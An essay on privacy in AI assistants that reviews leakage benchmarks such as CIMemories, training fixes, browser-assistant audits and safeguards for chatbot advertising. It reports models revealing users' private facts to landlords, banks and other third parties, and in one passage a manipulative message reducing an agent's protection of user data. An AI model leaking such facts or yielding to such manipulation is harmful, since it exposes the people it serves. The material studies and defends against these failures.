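Language models can read free text and work out what it reveals, a job that DeYoung and colleagues left to people. Many researchers now do without the logic as well. They describe the sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle in ordinary sentences, and ask a model whether the flow is appropriate. A tester could write, for example, that a parent tells an assistant about a separation, and that the company uses this to choose advertisements without asking the parent. This method is quick and cheap, but it provides no rule that anyone can inspect, and rewording the question may change the answer.

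Three benchmarks from 2024 established the approach. ConfAIde used scenarios in four tiers, and GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information in 39% of cases. PrivacyLens turned short scenarios into tasks for agents and found that models leaked facts while acting for a user even when they could answer questions about the relevant norms. CI-Bench widened the coverage, using 44,000 synthetic dialogues in eight domains.

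### How CIMemories works

These benchmarks mostly gave a model one secret to keep and one fact to share, but an assistant with memory may hold a hundred facts about a person. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at Meta, tested this harder case.

The researchers created profiles of fictional people. For each person, a program generated a name, age and address, and the researchers sampled three life events, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair, from a list they had prepared. A language model then wrote up to seven facts about each event in each of nine domains, including health, finance and relationships. The ten profiles in the main test average 147 facts each. The researchers paired each profile with about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord. For each task, the model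 being tested received the whole profile, in a format copied from ChatGPT's memory, and wrote the message to the recipient.

To score the messages, the researchers had GPT-5 sort the facts into those the task needed and those the person would not want to share. GPT-5 did this ten times in each of three roles: someone who distrusts organisations, a pragmatist, and someone unconcerned about privacy. The researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed. The average task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold, and the other 56 did not count towards the score.

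The benchmark has two scores:

violation = facts revealed at least once where they did not belong ÷ facts that some task required the model to withhold

completeness = necessary facts shared ÷ necessary facts, averaged over the tasks

The violation score measures the worst case by counting a fact as leaked if the model reveals it even once in a task that requires withholding it. Suppose a profile has 100 facts that at least one task requires the model to withhold. If the model writes 39 faultless messages and then tells a landlord about a suspended nursing licence, it scores 1%. The score stays the same if the model leaks that fact again or writes good messages afterwards. This is appropriate because the landlord cannot unlearn the fact. The test also measures completeness because a model could otherwise get a perfect violation score by writing blank messages.

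### What the models leaked

The table gives the results when each model wrote every message five times.

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

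Mireshghallah and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which models leak less mainly by giving less information overall. GPT-4o fits that pattern, but GPT-5 does better than four of the other models on both scores, so a model does not have to leak more to be useful.

GPT-5 leaked more facts as it completed more tasks, revealing 0.1% of those it should have withheld after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote each message five times, the figure reached 25.1%. If every fact had been equally likely to leak on each new attempt, five attempts would have revealed about 40% (1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵ ≈ 0.40). The lower figure suggests that GPT-5 partly repeated the same leaks, but it also revealed new facts in answer to identical prompts. A company that tested each message once would have missed most of the facts that leaked over five attempts.

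The models usually identified the right subject but shared too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14.3% of those it did not need. Other leaks involved unrelated subjects. A message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus, and one to a bank officer included the applicant's weight before and after a diet.

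Larger models did better only up to a point. Instructions to protect privacy made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts along with inappropriate ones. Step-by-step reasoning was more promising, since it reduced violations in a Qwen3 model with almost no loss of completeness. Adding more irrelevant facts to memory, which gave the assistant more to withhold in each message, steadily increased violations and left completeness unchanged.

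The scores have some weaknesses. GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have helped it. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged what each message revealed and counted a fact only if the message stated all of it outright, so hints were not penalized. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only when read together, and that much of the published data has no labels. Some of the unlabeled data may be cases where GPT-5's answers disagreed.

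### Results from 2026

The eight models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now. *CI-Work*, a 2026 benchmark, tests workplace agents that search a company's internal documents to complete a task and must pass on what is essential while withholding what is sensitive. Frontier models had violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%, and those that completed the tasks better often violated privacy more. The rates are not comparable with those in CIMemories because the tasks and scoring differ, but they suggest that the problem continued after the 2025 models.

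A model that keeps information in its context may stop doing so after further training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make it overshare from memory. In one example, the model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company would therefore need to repeat its privacy tests after every round of training, even training unrelated to privacy.

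### Training models to hold back

Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest penalising violations during training. Lan, Inan and colleagues had already tried this in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They generated about 700 synthetic examples, each with a task, some information about a user, and lists of what the answer should and should not contain. The model reasoned about the context before answering, and training reinforced the answers that earned a high reward:

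reward = share of required items included − share of forbidden items included

Suppose the writer of the late-night message asks an assistant to email the school about a later pick-up. The email needs the new time and the name of the person collecting the child. It should not mention the separation, the sleeplessness, the mortgage or the salary. An email with both required items and one of the four forbidden ones scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A blank email scores 0, and so does one that includes everything.

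Lan and colleagues report that training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure with little loss in task performance. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which was not used in training. However, the reward depends on matching words, so an email saying "it's just the two of us now" could receive the full reward even though it reveals the separation to the school.

Other researchers have changed the prompt or the system around the model. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2024) built assistants that fill in web forms for a user, and found that they shared information more appropriately when the prompt made them reason about the information flow first. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) used a separate model to pick out the facts a task needs before the assistant talks to anyone. The assistant doesn't have the user's other data, so outsiders can't talk it into revealing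 that data. In their test, a manipulative message cut an ordinary agent's protection of user data from 94% to 45%, while the restricted agent kept 97% of the data safe.

Both designs protect the user from third parties, but the company that owns the assistant still receives everything the user shares. *Protecting Users from Themselves* (Ngong et al., 2025) proposes a tool that warns users before they send a prompt. It runs on the user's own device, finds details that the request does not need, and suggests a rewording. For the question about the house, it might keep the salary and the mortgage and remove the mention of the husband. The company would then never receive that detail, so it would not need to promise to keep it out of advertising.

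But the writer may want the assistant to know personal details. An answer about the ten-year-old will be worse if it leaves out why the child is upset, and someone awake at two in the morning may not want software to edit their account. Four of the eight disabled adults who discussed controls on individual messages with Taheri and colleagues did not want them. Participants generally preferred to control where information could go, who could see it and how long it stayed, and those controls depend on the company.

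### Whose norms the benchmarks use

Some specialists in the theory doubt that such tests measure contextual integrity at all. In *Position* (2025), Yan Shvartzshnaider, who led the survey of university norms, and Vasisht Duddu argue that research on language models applies the theory inadequately. As Taheri and colleagues summarise the complaint, researchers treat the theory as a checklist, when it is an account of norms that actual communities have developed. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object to careless experiments, such as those that ignore how much a model's answers vary with the wording of a prompt.

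CIMemories, which came out later the same year, is open to much of this criticism. Its tasks specify a recipient and a purpose but no transmission principle, so they don't distinguish a landlord who has promised confidentiality from one who would pass the information on. Its norms are GPT-5's predictions of what three types of people would want to share, and wanting to withhold something is different from having a norm against its disclosure. The benchmark also omits the second stage of Nissenbaum's test, in which an established norm can be judged bad.

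Using models instead of people to label cases seems acceptable for obvious leaks to outsiders. Labelling one full profile by hand would take more than 9,000 judgments, and earlier studies found that models mostly agree with people about what is private or are more cautious. The researchers also discarded every case on which the three roles disagreed. It is hard to imagine a community in which an emergency room needs to know about a patient's bonus, so fieldwork would probably not change that label.

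The replies are much weaker for advertising, because people have had only months to consider what an assistant's advertising system may know, whereas they have had generations to work out what a landlord may know. When Taheri and colleagues asked a community about its norms, they found that participants had detailed norms for the assistant as a recipient and much sparser ones for the company behind it. If GPT-5's answers about advertising were unanimous, they might reflect little more than what its developers had trained it to say.

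### The recipient that the tests leave out

The recipients in CIMemories are people such as doctors, landlords and benefits officers. The company that runs the assistant is not among them, although it holds the whole profile. A model could score 0% for violations while the company used all 147 facts to choose advertisements. Training the assistant better would not prevent this, because the advertising system can access the conversation directly.

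Researchers have studied advertising, but rarely with language models. The survey by Tran and colleagues asked people about personalised advertising, among other purposes, but did not test software. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Datta, 2018) describes a system that Microsoft used to check the programs behind Bing's advertising. Staff wrote rules for data use in a simple formal language, such as a rule that advertising may not use a full IP address. Another tool labelled the company's data, tracked the labels from program to program and flagged possible breaches. Datta concedes that the policies in use were far from the norms of contextual integrity. The method would also struggle with chats, because a chat is a single block of text that can contain anything, whereas an IP address is stored in its own column.

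Datta also describes a way to detect when a system uses a fact that no column contains. A system uses a protected fact by proxy if some information inside the system strongly predicts the fact and also changes the output. For example, someone who buys unscented lotion and prenatal vitamins is probably pregnant. If those purchases cause a shop's software to send coupons for nappies, the software has used the pregnancy by proxy. This definition also works for embeddings, because a tester does not have to find the word "pregnant" anywhere in the system.

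### A test item built on the late-night message

A test of an advertising system could combine this definition with the two scores from CIMemories. Each item would need several versions so that a system could not pass by luck or by blocking everything.

| What the writer types | What the advertising system may use |
|---|---|
| The late-night message | Nothing |
| The next morning, a request for a packed-lunch recipe | The wish for a packed lunch, and nothing from the night before |
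| Three questions, about halving a lasagne, taking a name off a bill and a child walking home alone | The subject of each question, but not the separation they suggest together |
| "Show me refinancing offers", with the loan figures | The loan figures, but not the separation or the sleeplessness |

The tester would run each version many times, then repeat it with the sensitive fact removed and everything else unchanged. The tester would replace the message before the recipe request with a dull one of the same length, and change details in the three questions until they no longer suggest that anyone has moved out. The first score measures the effect of the fact by taking the share of advertisements on a related subject when the fact is present and subtracting the share when it is absent. The TikTok study calculated its profiling effect in much the same way.

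In a hypothetical test, family lawyers appear in 70 of 1,000 advertisements beside the recipe when the late-night message about the separation is in the history, and in 20 of 1,000 when it is not. This difference of five percentage points is far larger than chance would normally produce, so the system has used the information about the separation and fails the test. It would fail even if its owner had never created a label for separated people.

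The second score is meant to catch useless systems. It would measure how often the recipe brings up a relevant ad, such as one for lunch boxes, and how often the request for refinancing brings up an ad for refinancing. The tester should also check that the assistant still mentions the single salary and the child when it answers the late-night message. Otherwise, a company could keep these facts from its advertising system by keeping them from the assistant too.

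An auditor with access to the company's computers could examine the search queries and embeddings that the advertising system receives. Another model would then try to infer from them whether the writer had separated from a partner. If half of the test conversations involve a separation, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy of 80% would show that information about the separation has reached the system, even if no advertisement has changed yet. CIMemories would miss this because its judge counts only what a message states in full.

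Somebody still has to justify the second column of the table. Tran and colleagues' scenarios could serve as a model, with the company's own advertising system in place of an outside recipient. The survey could replace "share" and "withhold" with the three outcomes from the glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider: the flow conforms to a norm, breaches one, or has no norm that applies to it. The survey might well produce the third outcome, since many people have never considered whether a chat at night should affect the advertisements they see the next morning. The tester would then have to argue from the purpose of the conversation and publish the argument with the score. The tester should not update the labels automatically from later surveys, because that would introduce the same drift.

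A company could also train its system to handle this one message and change nothing else. The tester would need hundreds of other messages that the company had not seen, such as one in which a business partner leaves instead of a husband, or one in which the person who can't sleep is worried about a visa.

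## An advertising system with limits built in

In March 2026 a reporter ran a crude version of such a test on DeepAI, a chatbot whose website received more than 12 million visits the month before. According to the Capitol Forum's *DeepAI Chatbot Displaying Unauthorized Amazon Ads* (2026), the reporter sent 52 prompts without an account, each time claiming to be 12 years old and raising a subject such as health, religion, sexual orientation or immigration status. Advertisements appeared directly under 45 of the answers.

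Nearly all of the advertisements matched what the supposed child had just confided. A boy who asked about antidepressants saw a $39.99 meditation course from a self-described healer who claimed to have been teaching since the time of the lost continent of Lemuria. When a child asked for resources on gender-affirming care, the chatbot declined to help, but an advertisement for an audiobook about being transgender appeared below its refusal. When another prompt asked for testosterone boosters, the chatbot advised caution "at your age". The software that wrote the answer had therefore registered the age, but the advertisement below it promoted a course on which boosters work.

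DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona, said the system generates the advertisements almost instantly by combining the user's prompt with a product, and that brands never receive the messages. This requires no stored profile. It was less clear who had supplied the advertisements. Amazon said third parties had misused its links to promote Audible, its audiobook service. DeepAI works with at least two advertising technology companies, but Baragona said one hadn't supplied the examples, and the other denied serving them. Limits can't be enforced on an advertisement if no company admits to supplying it, so a better system has to begin by recording who supplied each advertisement and who paid for it.

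### Ten assistants in the browser

The same boundaries can be missing where users see no advertisements. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular AI assistants that people add to Chrome to summarise web pages and answer questions about them. The researchers recorded and decrypted everything the browser sent. They opened 20 websites with each assistant. Half of the sites were private, such as a health portal, and the researchers logged in to these with their own accounts. On each page, they asked the assistant for a summary and then asked about a detail.

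The assistants sent their companies anything from part of a page to all of it. Merlin, which had a million installations, also collected what the researchers typed into forms. It collected medical records from a university health portal and a Social Security number entered on the US tax agency's site. It also sent users' questions, word for word, to Google Analytics, a service that measures website traffic.

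To test for profiling, the researchers invented a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding. They conveyed these traits by searching, by visiting pages that revealed them, or by having the assistant summarise those pages, and then asked the assistant yes-or-no questions about the user. They also asked it to suggest three holiday activities, both in the same tab and in a new one. They chose horse riding because an assistant would rarely suggest it by chance. In the search version, four assistants, including Sider and Monica, showed signs of profiling on all five traits and carried that information into a new tab. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling.

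An assistant can remember a user's wealth without anyone selling that information, and the audit did not examine how advertisements were chosen. None of the ten assistants monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking in the background. But nine of them produced their answers through their companies' own servers, and the researchers could see what data went to those servers but not what happened to it afterward.

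### Four places for a check

A better system would start with a rule that lets it use the request for a packed-lunch recipe, but not the separation, to choose ads. ChatGPT's ad system turns a chat into search queries, nominates candidate ads and runs an auction. In a system like this, the company could enforce the rule at four points.

| Position of the check | What it prevents | What it misses |
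|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant writes a memory | The separation becoming a lasting signal for later advertisements | The chat in progress, and old chats the system can still search |
| Before the system writes a search query | The separation entering the advertising system at all | Facts the software fails to recognise, or that only several harmless chats reveal together |
| When the system nominates candidates | Advertisements that obviously respond to the trouble, such as a divorce lawyer's | Ordinary advertisements chosen for a hidden reason, such as a mattress for someone who can't sleep |
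| After the auction | A tactless advertisement reaching the screen | Everything the system has already done with the fact |

The check before the query is the most valuable because a fact that never enters the advertising system can't affect relevance scores, prices or what the system learns from sales. But the check has to come before every step that uses the chat. ChatGPT's system also produces embeddings and has a language model propose advertisements, so removing a fact only from the search queries would still let it enter in two other ways.

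Deleting sensitive words from the chat would be weak protection, since GPT-4 could still often guess where Reddit users lived after a commercial tool had removed the obvious clues. Passing on only one topic from a fixed list would be safer. A choice among 300 topics carries about eight bits of information, far too little to describe a marriage. The topic must also be what the person asked for, because the list protects very little if the software can pick "mattresses" when someone mentions a sleepless night.

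The later checks are still useful because only they can compare the chat with an actual advertisement. The harmless topic "packed lunches" could match an advertisement for "easy lunches for newly single mums", which would not be harmless, at least given that user's history. If a check after the auction removes the divorce lawyer's advertisement, the runner-up may be a mattress company that the same message brought into the auction. The system should therefore show nothing, or choose again without the message.

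None of the four positions covers what happens after a click. If the writer taps an advertisement for a family lawyer and the company stores "interested in family law", the writer's separation has entered the advertising profile anyway. The company therefore needs a fifth check before it records anyone's reaction to an advertisement.

### Labels that stay with a fact

Blocking a memory altogether would often harm the user. The writer may well want the assistant to remember the separation the next time they ask about the ten-year-old. A company could instead store the fact with a label recording why the person shared it.

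```
fact:        separated since March
about:       the writer, the husband
given for:   advice about the house and the child
allowed use: answers
source:      late-night chat
delete:      with the source chat
```

The advertising system could access only data whose label lists advertising. Microsoft's tool for checking Bing's advertising, which Datta described, already labeled data and tracked the labels from program to program. For chats, the important addition is a rule that a note the assistant derives from other notes may be used only for purposes that all of its sources allow. If the assistant combines the separation with a recipe request and concludes that the writer now cooks for two, that conclusion may be used for recipes but not for advertising. The same rule applies to an embedding made from a whole chat.

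This rule fails when every source is harmless. The writer's three questions about the lasagne, the bill and the walk home might all carry labels that allow advertising, so the inference they support would be allowed too. The simplest remedy is to forbid the advertising system from combining requests from different chats. But someone who has planned a holiday over three conversations would then see no hotel offers in a fourth about something else, unless they had asked for them.

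A model would have to write most of the labels, and it would make mistakes. If "answers" is the only use allowed by default, a mistake usually costs the company some revenue. If advertising is allowed unless the model labels the information off limits, mistakes harm the user instead, because ads can then draw on information that should have been excluded.

### The industry's own proposals

Parts of the advertising industry have reached similar conclusions. Snyder wrote *Advertising in AI Chatbots* for the NAI, a self-regulatory body whose members include Criteo and Adobe, which both work with ChatGPT's advertising programme. Snyder recommends using the least specific signal that keeps an advertisement relevant, limiting how long advertising topics last, and not turning sensitive conversations into lasting targeting categories. Snyder argues that people who share something sensitive need to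 trust that it "will not become an advertising signal in the future". This is a limit on how information is used, and it goes further than anything OpenAI has promised.

Snyder compares chats to email. California's privacy law treats the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, and an AI company would presumably argue that it is the intended recipient of chats. Google stopped using the contents of Gmail messages to personalise advertisements after announcing the change in 2017, which shows that a large advertising company can give up data this intimate and stay in business.

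The essay sets looser limits on targeting based on the current chat, which it regards as a fairly familiar form of contextual advertising as long as it uses only the general topic. It relies on exclusions to deal with conversations like the late-night message, and criticises OpenAI's policy for vague terms such as "sensitive user journeys". But it doesn't propose a maximum error rate or a way to test whether companies keep their promises.

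### What a good filter still misses

All of these designs need software that recognises sensitive chats. In *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, a critic asks how a language model could do that among billions of highly personal questions. To illustrate with assumed rates, suppose that 5% of 1,000,000 chats are sensitive, and that the software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

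| | Sensitive chats | Harmless chats |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked from advertising | 47,500 | 19,000 |
| Allowed | 2,500 | 931,000 |

The errors add up for anyone who discusses a problem over many chats. If the software misses 5% of sensitive chats and its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one of 20 chats about a divorce (1 − 0.95²⁰). With profile targeting, one missed chat may be enough for the divorce to affect which ads the person sees.

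A stricter setting might catch 99% of sensitive chats and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. It would miss only 500 sensitive chats but block 95,000 harmless ones. If advertising brings in $5 per 1,000 chats, blocking the 76,000 additional harmless chats costs the company $380, or 19 cents for each of the 2,000 sensitive chats newly protected. That seems a low price for keeping a diagnosis out of advertising, though the total would be noticeable for a company with billions of chats.

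If a second check caught 80% of what the first one missed, only 500 of the 2,500 sensitive chats would get through. It would probably catch fewer, because two models tend to miss the same things, such as a short, practical message from someone in serious trouble. Models have also judged information flows unevenly in tests, so a company shouldn't assume that even the first check would catch 95%.

### What a click gives away

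Even with a perfect filter, clicks can leak information if the company lets a lender target "newly separated homeowners" and send them to a landing page used only for that campaign. How much the lender learns about each visitor depends on how accurate the targeting is. Suppose the system shows the advertisement to 100,000 people, of whom 30,000 are newly separated homeowners. If 2% of those click, and 0.5% of the others, the page gets 600 visitors from the intended group and 350 from outside it. If the lender assumes every visitor is newly separated, it will be right 63% of the time. Once visitors fill in a form, it can store that guess with their names. Even before that, the page an advertisement leads to will collect information about whoever arrives, a researcher at the watchdog Check My Ads told The Capitol Forum.

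The problem is much older than chatbots. Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, showed by experiment that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting to obtain private information about its users, although Facebook had designed the system with privacy in mind. An attacker who knows enough about someone to aim an advertisement at them alone can add a guess, such as their sexual orientation, to the targeting criteria and see whether the advertisement is shown. Facebook responded promptly when Korolova reported the findings in July 2010. Yet Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018), in *Facebook's Advertising Platform*, showed that advertisers could still target individuals without their realising that nobody else saw the advertisement. DataEthics describes a study in which about $1,000 of advertising was enough to track a chosen person between home, work and other sensitive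 places.

Neither OpenAI's minimum size for customer lists nor its loose context hints prevent the lender from targeting a sensitive group. If the company rejected hints that describe such a group, the lender might instead ask for conversations about "taking a name off a joint mortgage", which would find many of the same people.

A more reliable limit would allow an advertiser to learn from a click only what the person could have read in the advertisement. If a lender shows "Lower your monthly payment" only to separated people, someone who taps it can't see that they are revealing their separation, as they could if the advertisement said "Refinancing after a separation". To enforce this limit, the company could require one landing page for each advertisement text, whatever the targeting, and strip out codes that distinguish one campaign from another. Advertisers would object, because they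 use those codes to work out which campaigns are profitable.

### Attribute privacy

Advertisers could get that information from the company as totals instead, but totals also reveal things about people. A common protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a total so that the result would look nearly the same whether or not any one person was in the data. This protects individuals, but Hogan and colleagues are concerned with what totals reveal about a group.

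Suppose the lender shows "Keep the house on one income" to 10,000 people and "Lower your monthly payment" to another 10,000 from the same audience. The first gets 200 clicks and the second 100. The noise typically changes the difference by about 20 clicks. That is enough to hide whether the writer of the late-night message clicked, but the lender can still tell that many people in the audience live on one income. If the lender had shown each advertisement to only 1,000 people, the difference would have been about 10 clicks, too small to distinguish from the noise. The lender can overcome the noise by buying a larger campaign. Hogan and colleagues measure leakage in much this way, by how much larger a campaign must be before a protected system reveals as much as an unprotected one.

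They evaluate advertising by a different standard, attribute privacy, which concerns facts about a whole group, such as what share of an audience is separated. No useful advertising system can meet this standard perfectly, as their meal-kit example illustrates.

For chats, the standard's main benefit is that it requires the company to say which attributes it protects. A company could name separation, illness and debt, and limit how much its reports reveal about those, while still telling a meal-kit seller that its customers like quick recipes. Hogan and colleagues want reports to account for how sensitive the targeting was, which existing proposals for private measurement largely ignore. The lender might then get only one total for its whole campaign, while the meal-kit company gets a detailed comparison.

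Attribute privacy doesn't determine which attributes belong on the list. That depends on norms, which Hogan and colleagues use contextual integrity to assess. Limits on reports also don't stop the lender from getting information through its landing page, or the AI company from using the separation to choose the advertisement.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers have already used invented users to study advertising in ChatGPT. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* summarises *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a study by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published in August. They created 91 accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements. The odds of seeing an advertisement fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000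 of median household income, or roughly 64% for an additional $50,000. The study found no significant effect of race, but its sample was too small to rule one out. It also couldn't explain the income effect, which might come from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or the content of the simulated conversations.

The researchers saw about one advertisement for every 35 conversations. To test for misuse of a painful chat by collecting 1,000 advertisements shown to users with a separation in their chat history and 1,000 shown to users without one, a tester would therefore need about 70,000 conversations, though fewer if advertisements have since become more common. AI agents can now do much of the typing. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) bases its invented users on survey data and compares each one with itself under different conditions,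 so the agent's biases largely cancel out.

An older tool, *XRay* (2014), could help find which chat was responsible. It matched advertisements in Gmail to the emails, or combinations of emails, that they targeted. To apply the same approach to chats, researchers would give many accounts different selections from the same 20 conversations, then check which conversations the accounts that get the lawyer's advertisement have in common.

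Tests with invented users can't detect targeting that depends on purchase records or a clinic's customer list, because invented users appear in neither. Researchers may also have to deceive the company, since a system that recognises a tester can treat the tester differently. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the legal risk this deception creates for researchers.

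### What OpenAI withholds from advertisers

Advertisers also want to see more. A media buyer quoted in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* complained that they "can't see exactly what users are asking" when an ad appears. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers also can't see the queries OpenAI's system writes to find matches, and that the company has no plans to report results by prompt.

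Refusing to give advertisers detailed reports protects users. If a lender's report listed "can I keep the house on one salary" with one click at 2.14 a.m., the lender could look up who had visited its site at 2.14 and learn what that person had typed. But without such reports, neither an honest lender nor a journalist who buys advertisements to investigate can find out that the system has been showing loans to people in despair. It is probably best to keep refusing advertisers these reports but give an independent auditor access to them.

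*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two outside firms that check whether advertisements appear in settings that suit a brand. An auditor working for users would examine the same placement process to judge whether it was appropriate for the advertisement to draw on the conversation.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor could work without reading any real person's chats, but would first need test accounts inside the real system and a record of every step: the topic or query that left the chat, the candidate ads, their scores, and what each check blocked. They would also need to rerun an ad selection with one fact removed, which outsiders can only approximate with thousands of accounts. To investigate whether clicks leak information, they would need advertisers' context hints and landing pages.

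Measuring the filter's errors is harder. At the rates assumed above, only 2,500 of the 933,500 chats that the filter allows are sensitive. An auditor sampling those chats at random would have to read about 37,000 private conversations to find 100 mistakes, which would itself seriously invade users' privacy. Testing with invented messages avoids this and shows how often the filter misses a given kind of trouble, but not how common that kind is among real users. Volunteers who donate their chats, as 1,057 people did for Zaman and Garimella, could help estimate that, although people with the most to hide are probably the least likely to volunteer.

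Users could do some of the checking themselves if each advertisement listed the facts behind it. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* criticised "Sponsored" labels for not showing people what data an advertisement is based on. With labelled facts, the system could show "chosen because you asked for a packed-lunch recipe", and an auditor could compare that explanation with the internal record. The auditor would have to repeat the comparison whenever the company retrained a model or changed the auction, preferably without warning the company.
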